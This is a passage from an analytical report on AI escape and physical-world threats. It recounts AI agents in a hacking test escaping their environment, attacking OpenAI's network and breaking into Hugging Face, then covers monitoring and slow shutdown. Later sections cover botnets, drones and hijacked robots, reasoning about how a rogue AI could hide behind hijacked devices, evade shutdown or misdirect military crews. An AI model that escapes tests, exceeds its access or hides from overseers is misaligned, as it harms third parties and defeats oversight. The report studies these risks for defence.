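| 27 June | An alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The package store had crashed, and agents had administrator access to it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
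| 13 July | Hugging Face had found an intruder | Hugging Face locked it out |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face was much quicker. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of its internal credentials, early on a Saturday, and the last action in its logs on Monday afternoon. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's monitoring uses language models to pick out suspicious events, and other models reconstructed the attack from the logs in hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own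 computers.

But Hugging Face could close only its own systems, and it did not know who was running the agents. OpenAI could have switched them off but was unaware that it needed to. Agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network for another six days. In the five and a half hours between the final alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, and took full control of one of the machines the package store ran on.

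OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident is a weak test of it. People also investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and let testing continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better detection would.

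Switching everything off took longer still. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and reported that the experimental family of models was shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. Another version from the same family then turned up, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July, nine days after realising what had happened. The company also delayed training runs for its most advanced models while it tightened security. OpenAI needed nine days to find every running version even with full access to its own data centres, so an outsider looking for copies of a model on rented machines would presumably need longer.

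### Open infrastructure or a badly run test?

There is a good case for treating all this as a testing failure. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, turned off their safeguards and connected them to a shared service with serious flaws. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. Hugging Face caught the intruder and repaired the damage.

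This explains why the agents looked for a way out, but not why they were able to get into Hugging Face, which had no part in setting up the test and was running its normal defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws there, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated part of the attack. Fixing OpenAI's test would leave other companies' systems just as vulnerable. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Anyone who runs an open model can deliberately leave out the safeguards.

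The break-in was not an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total combines faked results with escapes, so it is a poor measure of how often agents get into other people's systems. Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and they cite an incident during the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

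Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of the lab, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the US computer crime law that applied then. The comparison is useful because in both cases people learned more about the state of the network than about the intentions behind the program. The break-in suggests that software can get at other people's infrastructure more easily than sceptics claim, where that infrastructure is purely digital and processes strangers' files automatically.

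Their doubts about whether an AI could keep its access to the systems it reached hold up somewhat better. The agents lost access to Hugging Face within three days, and they depended on computers that their developer could switch off. If they had been running on rented or stolen chips, Hugging Face could still have locked them out, but ending the attack would have required finding out whose chips they were.

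## Networked sensors and devices: the Mirai botnet and after

Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests in July because they came from an OpenAI server. The same requests from somebody's router or television would have looked much less suspicious, and homes, shops and factories contain billions of devices like these. A networked sensor records data such as temperature, movement or video and sends it over a network. A controller can also act, such as by opening a valve or starting a motor. People often call such devices the Internet of Things (IoT). Most contain a small, cheap computer that runs all day unattended.

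IoT Analytics (2026) counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 45% of them used by businesses. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) reports the same firm's forecast of 39 billion in 2030. But *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue* (Saunders, 2026) puts the 2025 total at just over 4 billion connections, presumably because Saunders's firm defines the category more narrowly. The number of devices that criminals have hijacked is a better guide than either total to how many an AI could take over, because home routers and company firewalls shield many devices from outsiders.

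### How Mirai spread

A botnet is a group of hijacked devices that someone controls remotely. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, three people who sold protection for Minecraft game servers built the Mirai botnet in 2016 to attack servers and then charge for stopping the attacks. They used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send a server so much traffic that it can't respond to real users.

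*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracks the botnet over seven months. Each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find others that accepted remote logins, then tried to log in with username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. This worked because manufacturers often gave every unit of a model the same password and left remote login switched on. Buyers were supposed to change the password, but many probably didn't know that devices such as video recorders had one.

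Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. Early on, the number doubled about every 76 minutes. At that rate, it would have grown from 11,000 after ten minutes to more than half a billion within 20 hours, so the early growth rate did not predict growth over the rest of the day. The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November.

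Most of the devices Mirai infected were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, but the exact number of each is unknown. Antonakakis and colleagues could identify only 31.5% of the responses they collected from infected devices. They reported shares rather than counts because one device could appear several times. Of the devices that answered over a secure web connection, 36.8% were cameras or video recorders and 6.3% were routers. Of those that answered over an older file-transfer system, 49.5% were routers.

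Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be infected again if its password stayed the same. By February 2017 the botnet had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. The number on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some internet providers had intervened. A few providers could reach many of the infected devices, because ten networks had held 44.3% of all infections the previous September.

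The peak in November came from a modified version that exploited a flaw in home routers. It knocked 900,000 of Deutsche Telekom's routers offline, apparently by mistake. Bursztein reports in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the man responsible told a court he had only wanted to control the routers quietly and use them in attacks. Deutsche Telekom was able to fix them fairly quickly by sending them automatic updates.

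### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's code became public in September 2016, and other groups have been adapting it since. Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, estimated that one descendant, Aisuru, had 1 to 4 million infected devices in the third quarter of 2025. That November, Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf launched an attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) per second, about 50 times the volume of Mirai's 2016 attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) reports that the attack lasted 35 seconds and that Cloudflare blocked it automatically. The combined botnet had more than 2 million Android devices, mostly off-brand televisions.

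On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized servers and web domains that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the people running them. The four had hijacked over 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). That is about one in every 7,000 of the devices IoT Analytics counts. Kimwolf and one of the others could also reach devices that firewalls would normally have protected.

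Some counts are much higher. TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026) reports that the largest botnet tracked by the security firm Qrator Labs grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year. That count may be too high, because a device's internet address can change many times. MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) describes an earlier botnet of about 400,000 computers that authorities put at 10 to 15 million, partly because they had counted addresses over ten months. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai activity from 55.4 million addresses, although the botnet never had many more than 600,000 devices at once. The attack that TechRadar links to the larger botnet peaked at little more than 2 terabits per second, far below Aisuru's peak with fewer devices, so either the count is too high or the attackers used only part of the botnet.

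The March operation did not end these botnets. Only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers survived it, but within four months Censys found more than twice as many as before the operation. That figure is rough because it comes from a public list that anyone can add to. Nokia, which helped with the operation, reported that Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets, while the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to 8 or 9 million.

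The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) is more positive about the operation, and suggests that it explains why attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The timing does not fit very well, because these attacks first rose about sixfold in the three months after the operation. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 of them, which leaves only about 130 for the first quarter. Cloudflare also noted a shift during that half-year from botnets to attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers, so the totals may be a poor measure of botnet activity. In the third quarter, Cloudflare still classified 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked as Mirai, according to its next report (2026).

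Later botnets may be harder to shut down. TechRadar describes one system that stores its commands on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly. Infected devices look up their instructions there, so the police have no central server to seize. But takedowns continue. *Google Dismantles XCPE Botnet Enrolled in 1.3 Million Boxes* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of over 1.3 million television set-top boxes in November 2026.

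### What an AI could do with hijacked devices

Since 2016, criminals have found a large market for using device botnets to hide the source of internet traffic. MalwareTech reasonably thought that year that such botnets were not useful for much besides DDoS attacks. A residential proxy network passes its customers' traffic through household devices, so that it appears to come from an ordinary home. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes one such network, NetNut, which Google estimates had at least 2 million devices. In one week in June 2026, Google counted 316 separate groups of attackers using devices it suspected were part of NetNut.

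Connecting through a hijacked device would be useful to an AI with rented or stolen compute, because the internet address in the cloud provider's records would point to a stranger's television. The AI would not have to hijack devices itself. The operators of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March sold access to other criminals, and Google says that the proxy industry depends on overlapping botnets that people constantly resell. Because the botnets overlap, adding up their sizes would count some devices more than once.

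Floods of traffic are less obviously useful to an AI. In October 2016, a Mirai attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many people off from Amazon, Twitter and PayPal for part of a day. Bursztein thinks the real targets were gaming services. An AI could use a similar attack to disrupt communication between the people trying to stop it, but this would draw a lot of attention to the AI, and companies such as Cloudflare can now absorb far larger attacks.

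An AI could use hijacked cameras to watch a place in real time. Censys found over 82,000 internet-reachable wireless cameras running web software that its developers abandoned in 2005, though their video was not necessarily open to anyone. Cameras in random homes and shops would rarely show anything an AI needed to see, so a few in the right building would be more useful than a large number elsewhere.

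Botnets are a very poor source of compute. Suppose that each of 3 million hijacked devices could perform 10 billion useful operations a second, which is generous for a camera:

3 × 10⁶ devices × 10¹⁰ operations per second = 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

This equals about 75 H100 chips, at the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for each. A million dollars would rent 555 of them for a month.

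Limited memory and slow connections are further obstacles. If each device had a quarter of a gigabyte free, one copy of a trillion-parameter model would need 4,000 devices, and in the simplest arrangement the calculation for each word would pass through all of them in turn. At 50 milliseconds per step, a single word would take more than three minutes. A better television box might run a small model by itself, but that would not help an AI compete with a leading developer. Hijacked devices would add almost nothing to an AI's capabilities, though they could make it harder to find.

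### Whether sensor data would speed up AI

If training data runs short after 2028, as Chan and colleagues expect, developers might look to sensors, which produce enough of it. A camera sending 2 megabits a second generates about 22 gigabytes a day, and a million of them would generate about 22 petabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes each. The cameras would produce over 300 times as much data every day.

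Most of that would be footage of empty corridors. A bigger problem for training robots is that a security camera records what happened but not the motor commands that would make it happen again, and the most direct way to teach a robot to pick up a cup is with recordings of both. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) makes a related criticism of the IoT as a whole, arguing that it succeeded in "digitizing perception" but did little to help anyone act on it. Manufacturers also built thousands of incompatible systems, so even collecting the data in one place would be expensive.

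Recordings of robots at work are much scarcer. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling objects, one of the largest collections anyone had announced, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours to read Llama 3's training text, assuming three words for every four tokens. At its current rate, Generalist AI would need over 1,400 years to record that many hours. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video and touch readings contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, but the gap is so large that a more careful comparison would probably still show a shortage.

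More of this data seems to help. Generalist AI reported that its models' errors in predicting a robot's next movements fell steadily as it added training data, although this is a company's account of its own product. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University found that robots coped better with unfamiliar places and objects when their training covered more places and objects, and that the improvement roughly followed a power law. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped making much difference, so a company can't rely on running one robot in one laboratory for years.

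The case for a lasting shortage is that physical data takes time to collect. A robot learning to fold towels has to wait for each towel to fall, whereas a computer can copy a library in minutes. Developers can partly get around this by using more robots. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would need well over a century to record 750 million hours, while a million robots would need about seven weeks. The shortage could therefore end quite suddenly once robots are common, and the resulting data could help make better robots, but there are too few robots now for this loop to run fast.

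Simulation is the other way around the problem, because simulated robots can practise faster than real time and in thousands of copies. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, pays particular attention to how well skills learned in simulation transfer to real machines. Errors in how a simulator models friction or soft materials can teach a robot habits that fail on a real towel. Developers still need real data to find and correct those errors, but they might need much less of it than the comparison with text implies.

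### From sensors to industrial controllers

In factories, power stations and waterworks, sensors send their readings to industrial controllers, small computers that run pumps, valves and motors. These installations are called cyber-physical systems because networked software controls their physical behaviour. An AI that took over the controllers could operate the equipment as well as collect data from it. Morabito and Tatipamula point out that a hijacked self-driving vehicle is a weapon, unlike a hijacked thermostat, which is merely inconvenient.

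An intruder who gets into a controller also has to understand the process it runs, often without diagrams, and avoid alarming the operators, who may be able to shut the equipment down by hand. Doing damage takes less skill than keeping a plant running, as the accident with Deutsche Telekom's routers shows. An AI would have to learn to operate a factory if it wanted to use the output, but not if it only wanted to cause a crisis.

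The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on a seven-step attack against a simulated industrial control system. In results from March 2026, the newest models completed between one and two steps on average, and the best attempt reached three. On a simulated company network, the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps. This fits the view that controllers are harder to attack than office computers, but the models in that comparison came out in February 2026 or earlier. Some later models have probably got further, so the low score is weak evidence of what current models can do.

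### Device-security law and devices that nobody updates

Mirai depended on weaknesses that manufacturers could have removed cheaply, and lawmakers have started to require this. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network or another device. As adopted, it has two main deadlines:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.
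- From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, and manufacturers must supply security updates for as long as people can reasonably expect to use the product, normally at least five years.

Secure default settings would have stopped most of the original Mirai's spread. They would do less against Aisuru, whose operators keep looking for new flaws in devices, so the requirement for updates is probably more important now. Agents that can find new flaws, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, could presumably find them in cheap televisions too.

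American law is weaker. According to Censys, a 2020 federal law sets security standards only for devices the government buys, and a newer federal labelling scheme for consumer products is voluntary. Some states have their own rules, but coverage is uneven.

None of this does much to protect devices that people already own. The European security requirements do not apply to products sold before December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them. Boa, the web software that Censys found on cameras, was abandoned in 2005, but Censys found over 500,000 machines still running it. Chip makers include Boa in the kits they supply to manufacturers, who may not know that it is in their products. Owners generally cannot replace it themselves because the devices accept only complete updates from their manufacturers, which do not issue them for discontinued models.

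Morabito and Tatipamula note that AI software changes within days or weeks, while physical systems can stay in use for decades. A television box bought in 2027 could still be online in the mid-2030s, when AI agents may be far better at breaking into it. Internet providers could cut off such devices, as some apparently did with Mirai, but that would disconnect paying customers who didn't know anything was wrong.

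## Drones and other mobile robots: the war in Ukraine

A hijacked security camera would only let an AI watch a room, but a drone can travel to a target and, if somebody has fitted it with explosives, destroy that target. Ukraine made few drones before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and now makes millions a year, and software now does part of the flying. Hardly any other mobile machine has spread so fast, so the war is a good test of whether having many machines gives an AI much ability to act.

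### How many drones Ukraine makes

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives these annual totals for military drones:

| Year | Drones produced in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned |

Production rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, doubling about every ten months. *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports that the defence ministry repeated the last two figures in April.

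Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 differ widely. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) cites independent analysts who expected only 5 or 6 million. Ukrainian officials are asking allies to pay for the drones, so they have a reason to make the industry sound large, and they sometimes quote factories' capacity rather than their output. In June 2025, Janes reported Zelensky's statement that the country could build about 8 million a year but lacked the money, and Ukraine built about half that many.

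Deliveries are probably a better guide to production. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million small attack drones in 2025 (Hubina, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, 2025). By October 2026, its deliveries of all drones were almost 3.7 times those of the same period a year earlier (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). If deliveries of small attack drones grew at the same rate all year, they would reach nearly 9 million in 2026. This is only a rough check, because the agency may also be buying a larger share of what factories make, but it suggests that the analysts' estimate is too low.

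Estimates for Russia are less reliable. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) quotes Ukraine's General Staff as saying that Russia plans more than 7 million small attack drones in 2026. TechRadar, citing Ukrainian intelligence, gives a figure of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Both figures come from Ukrainian officials, but they are hard to reconcile.

Most of these drones fly once and explode, so far fewer exist at any moment than are made in a year. At 7 million a year, a month's production is about 580,000. An AI that took over every unused drone would get perhaps a few weeks' supply.

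The growth has also been mainly in assembly. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian companies make only 25% of the flight controllers (the small computers that keep a drone stable) and 14% of the electric motors for the country's small attack drones. China is still a critical supplier. A country with plenty of workshops can multiply its drone output quickly if someone else already mass-produces the motors, but this is little evidence of how fast it could multiply the motor factories.

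The drones fall into four main groups in KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025):

- **First-person-view (FPV) drones** are small, agile craft for precise attacks at short range. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.
- **Multicopter bombers** are larger and carry several munitions.
- **Middle-strike drones** hit targets well behind the front line.
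- **Deep-strike drones** attack strategic targets much further away.

FPV drones make up most of the total. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) puts annual production of middle-strike drones in the tens of thousands. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, according to *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (The Decoder, 2026).

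### What software does and what people do

An ordinary FPV drone depends completely on its pilot. If a hill blocks the radio signal, or the enemy jams it by broadcasting noise on the same frequency, the pilot loses control, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. Manufacturers have therefore concentrated on automating that stage.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes how one widely used guidance system, VGI-9, works. The pilot enters a PIN and flies the drone towards the target area. If jamming interrupts the signal, the pilot can switch on a kind of cruise control, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on to it. The drone steers itself to the target, even if the target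 is moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link still works.

Middle-strike drones rely more on software. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a general area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them to military targets they find. A weapons expert at Janes said the system had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

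| Task | FPV drone with a guidance module | Hornet drone |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and launching the drone | People | People |
| Choosing the area to attack | People | People |
| Flying there | Pilot, with some automatic help | Mostly software |
| Choosing the target | Pilot | Software, from types it has learned to recognise |
| Final approach | Software | Software |

The Hornet is hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's statement, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026), that a human still makes the decision to strike. This is clearly true of an FPV drone whose pilot picks out a particular truck, but with a Hornet it may mean only that somebody decided to send drones to a stretch of road. It is unclear how often an operator watches and confirms the target. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some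 Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December with drones that guided themselves.

Autonomy in the war has changed quickly. In March 2025, CSIS found that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist on the battlefield, and that June, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) still described a race to develop them. Ground robots are some way behind drones. When Ukraine carried out an attack entirely with robots and drones in December 2024, people steered all the machines remotely. Two years later, a Ukrainian brigade and a manufacturer claimed the first combat mission by an AI-controlled ground robot, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).

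### How much the guidance helps

The best-known estimate, from CSIS, is that automatic guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what would otherwise take eight or nine. But CSIS based its study on interviews with soldiers, officials and the manufacturers that sell the guidance.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives some idea of whether this is possible. Jajcay, a former FPV crew member, counted the results of his team's missions over six months in 2024 and 2025, when the team flew without automatic guidance. The drone hit the right target and exploded in 43% of flights. Russian jamming brought down 31%, and Ukrainian jamming and interference from other drones accounted for roughly 6% more. In about 10% of flights, the drone hit the target but the explosive failed.

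If guidance had turned every flight lost to jamming or interference into a hit, the team's success rate would have been about 80%. This matches the top of CSIS's range, but it is an upper limit because guidance takes over only once the pilot has found a target, and a drone that loses its signal earlier may never find one. Guidance also can't stop explosives from failing. Jajcay's rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions that his team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference. A rate of 70–80% is therefore believable for drones that get within sight of a target, but not for all the missions that commanders request.

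Axe argues that AI has since largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. Axe is probably right about the last part of the flight, but many of Jajcay's other complaints were about darkness, snow and bad workmanship.

The Ukrainian ministry's tests in September are the nearest thing to a controlled measurement. Seven companies each had up to three attempts. Their drones had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Two hits were enough to pass, and six companies passed. A system with a true hit rate of 70% would pass this test about 78% of the time, so five or six passes out of seven would be expected. But a system that hit only half the time would still pass half the time, so three attempts are weak evidence about any one product. The ministry's account also does not mention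 jamming, the main reason for buying the guidance.

The ministry says successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold between January and September. It does not give the starting number, and the increase could come from installing more modules rather than better ones.

### What an AI would need to use them

Ukraine's former defence minister claims that drones account for over 95% of battlefield strikes in the war (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But these strikes depend on an army's people and supplies.

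Most FPV drones are stored in boxes, and before one can fly, somebody has to charge the battery, attach the explosive and carry the drone close enough to the target. Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 kilometres from their targets. Newer models have reached 25 kilometres under jamming, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a fault that prevented take-off, which the crew usually found during preparation. They fixed what they could and stripped the rest for parts. An AI with no crew would have no way to unpack the drones, prepare them or repair the faulty ones.

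Explosives are a separate bottleneck, because a small drone does little damage without them. Jajcay's drones carried up to 1.5 kilograms. Even small drones that carry explosives are becoming somewhat less effective against vehicles. *To kill a Russian vehicle in one hit* (Axe, 2026) reports that layers of anti-drone armour can now survive repeated hits from FPV drones, so one Ukrainian battalion has started using much larger and more expensive drones against single vehicles.

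Even if an AI found crews to launch the drones, perhaps without knowing who had given the order, it would still have to control the drones. The computer on an FPV drone is far too small to run a leading AI model. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes a popular guidance module, says his software is very different from the AI that runs in data centres. An AI in a data centre would have to send commands by radio, and jamming would interrupt those as easily as it interrupts a pilot's.

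The methods that protect drones from jamming also make them harder to hijack in flight. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so they have no radio link for an intruder to take over. Euromaidan Press reports that 30–50% of FPV drones in some Russian units use such cables, compared with about 15% of Ukraine's. A drone steering itself towards a target does not need to receive commands. An intruder would do better to change the software before launch, when the drone is on a workbench or at the factory.

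That would mean dealing with many different products. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and the armed forces use over 70 different AI targeting systems, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). CSIS describes one guidance kit that can take up to a month to fit to a new type of drone, because engineers have to make adjustments by hand. This variety causes problems for the army, but a break-in at one company would affect only that company's drones.

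Drones from different companies have some components in common. Several manufacturers may buy the same imported flight controller, and CSIS notes that developers build on free software such as ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. A flaw in a shared component could affect drones from many companies.

The more serious weak point is probably Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared system for showing where friendly and enemy forces are. The military increasingly requires drones to feed information into such systems. An AI that could alter what officers see in Delta might get crews to attack the wrong target without taking control of any drones. The physical obstacles would not protect against this, because the crews would charge, load and launch the drones themselves, believing the order was genuine.

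An AI may not need to break in if an army lets it direct the fighting. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. An army that gives an AI this role also gives it trained crews, explosives and a reason for people to obey it. The army could take these back by telling the crews to stop following the AI's orders, but it might be very reluctant to do so in the middle of a battle.

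### Civilian drones and the rules on flying them out of sight

Civilian drones are individually less dangerous but easier to reach over the internet. Delivery companies manage their aircraft from central systems, and one person may oversee several at once. Some inspection drones are kept in a weatherproof box at the site they inspect, such as a power station. The box recharges the drone and launches it on command from an office that may be hundreds of miles away. Agricultural drones need more human help, because someone has to refill the spray tank and usually change the batteries. People also have to load most parcels onto delivery drones.

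Manufacturers can change how these machines behave after selling them. In January 2025, DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, stopped blocking its drones from entering restricted airspace in the United States. Pilots now get a warning they can dismiss. DJI made the change remotely by updating its flying apps and data. The update was legal, and aviation authorities have their own rules against flying near airports, but it shows that one company can remove a safety feature from a very large number of drones at once.

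Most countries restrict drone flights beyond the operator's sight, partly because a distant pilot may not notice another aircraft. In the United States, the standard rules for small drones require the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed replacing case-by-case waivers with general rules for routine low-altitude flights out of sight. Companies would need a permit or certificate, and responsibility would move from individual pilots to the company and its supervisors. The proposal also included cybersecurity requirements.

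The European Union allows low-risk flights without prior permission only if the drone stays in sight. An operator who wants to fly further must generally either get authorisation from the national aviation authority or declare that the flight follows one of a few standard scenarios.

These rules affect an AI mainly indirectly, by limiting the size of remotely operated drone fleets and making companies keep track of their flights. They do not physically stop a hijacked drone. General permission to fly drones out of the operator's sight would allow larger fleets. Each person would probably also supervise more aircraft, leaving less time to notice one behaving strangely.

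### RAND's warning about hijacked robots

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, considers what might happen if such fleets became much larger and more capable. It warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". These robots include cars, drones, and household and business machines. The paper explicitly excludes robots that a hostile country builds and uses in war, so Ukraine's drones are not an example of the threat it describes.

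Vermeer and colleagues worry that people would buy robots for ordinary purposes and put them in homes, streets and workplaces, where an attacker could take control of them. They compare this to an insider threat, in which someone an organisation trusts turns against it. The attacker might be a criminal, a foreign government or an AI that nobody controls. In their most detailed scenario, hijacked machines carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads and keep emergency services out.

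The paper's argument is strongest for robots that can move around, handle objects and run an AGI model on their own computers. Such a robot, unlike a hijacked delivery drone, could pick up the explosives itself. The port scenario does not explain who would supply the explosives or load them onto the drone. Humanoid robots might eventually do this work, but the paper describes the market for them as nascent.

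Today's fleets are also too varied for a single update to reach millions of robots of every kind. Each manufacturer has its own update system and normally checks that an update is genuine before installing it. What matters is the size of the largest fleet that takes updates from the same source, which may still be very large. TechRadar puts China's production at about 2 million drones a year, most of them basic civilian models, and DJI makes a great many of these. But a large share of such drones are probably in storage with flat batteries. A fleet of driverless taxis is much smaller but would be more dangerous, because the cars are heavy, charged and already on the road.

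However, variety is weaker protection than it looks. Mirai spread across devices from many manufacturers because they shared default passwords, and Vermeer and colleagues suggest that an attacker might exploit a flaw common to many robots. An AI could also write a separate attack for each model, which would be tedious for human hackers but fairly easy for hundreds of AI agents. Hijacked robots would be harder to use than Mirai's devices, because almost any device can send internet traffic, while steering a car and flying a drone take different skills. RAND's claim seems right about individual fleets but exaggerated about robots in general, at least for now.

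Vermeer and colleagues propose three layers of remedies. Designers should make robots safe to begin with, for instance by having a faulty robot go somewhere harmless and wait. Manufacturers should meet required levels of security against tampering and hacking. Governments should use liability and standards, and ban the most dangerous combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues would ban the sale of armed, generally capable robots with AGI for any civilian use, and suggest that governments could also ban large autonomous drones that would do great damage if they crashed.

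They also want designers to favour specialised robots and leave out any sensor, arm or computing power that the job doesn't need. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. This is probably their most useful suggestion, because it limits the harm even if every other defence fails and nobody has discovered the attack. It is also expensive, since a company would rather buy one robot that can do ten jobs than ten specialised robots. They acknowledge that few if any broad restrictions would avoid an economic cost.

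Some of their more specific proposals have drawbacks. One would let robots install updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station. This would prevent an attacker from changing a whole fleet in flight, and would barely affect warehouse robots that recharge every day. But it would also slow down urgent repairs like the one Deutsche Telekom sent to its routers in 2016. Another proposal would require robots to carry a wireless receiver that can trigger a safe shutdown. Authorities could then shut down a hijacked fleet within minutes, if the hijacker had not disabled the receivers. But anyone who learned to fake the signal could shut down a healthy fleet just as fast.

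The war in Ukraine suggests a limit to another proposal, which is to keep AGI out of robot controllers and use only narrow AI for navigation and similar tasks. Ukraine's guidance modules are already narrow AI, and they guide drones into moving vehicles. An advanced AI elsewhere could choose the targets and leave the flying to similar software. The restriction would still be worthwhile for humanoid robots, which need to deal with unfamiliar situations, but it would achieve much less for drones.

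### Rules on autonomous weapons

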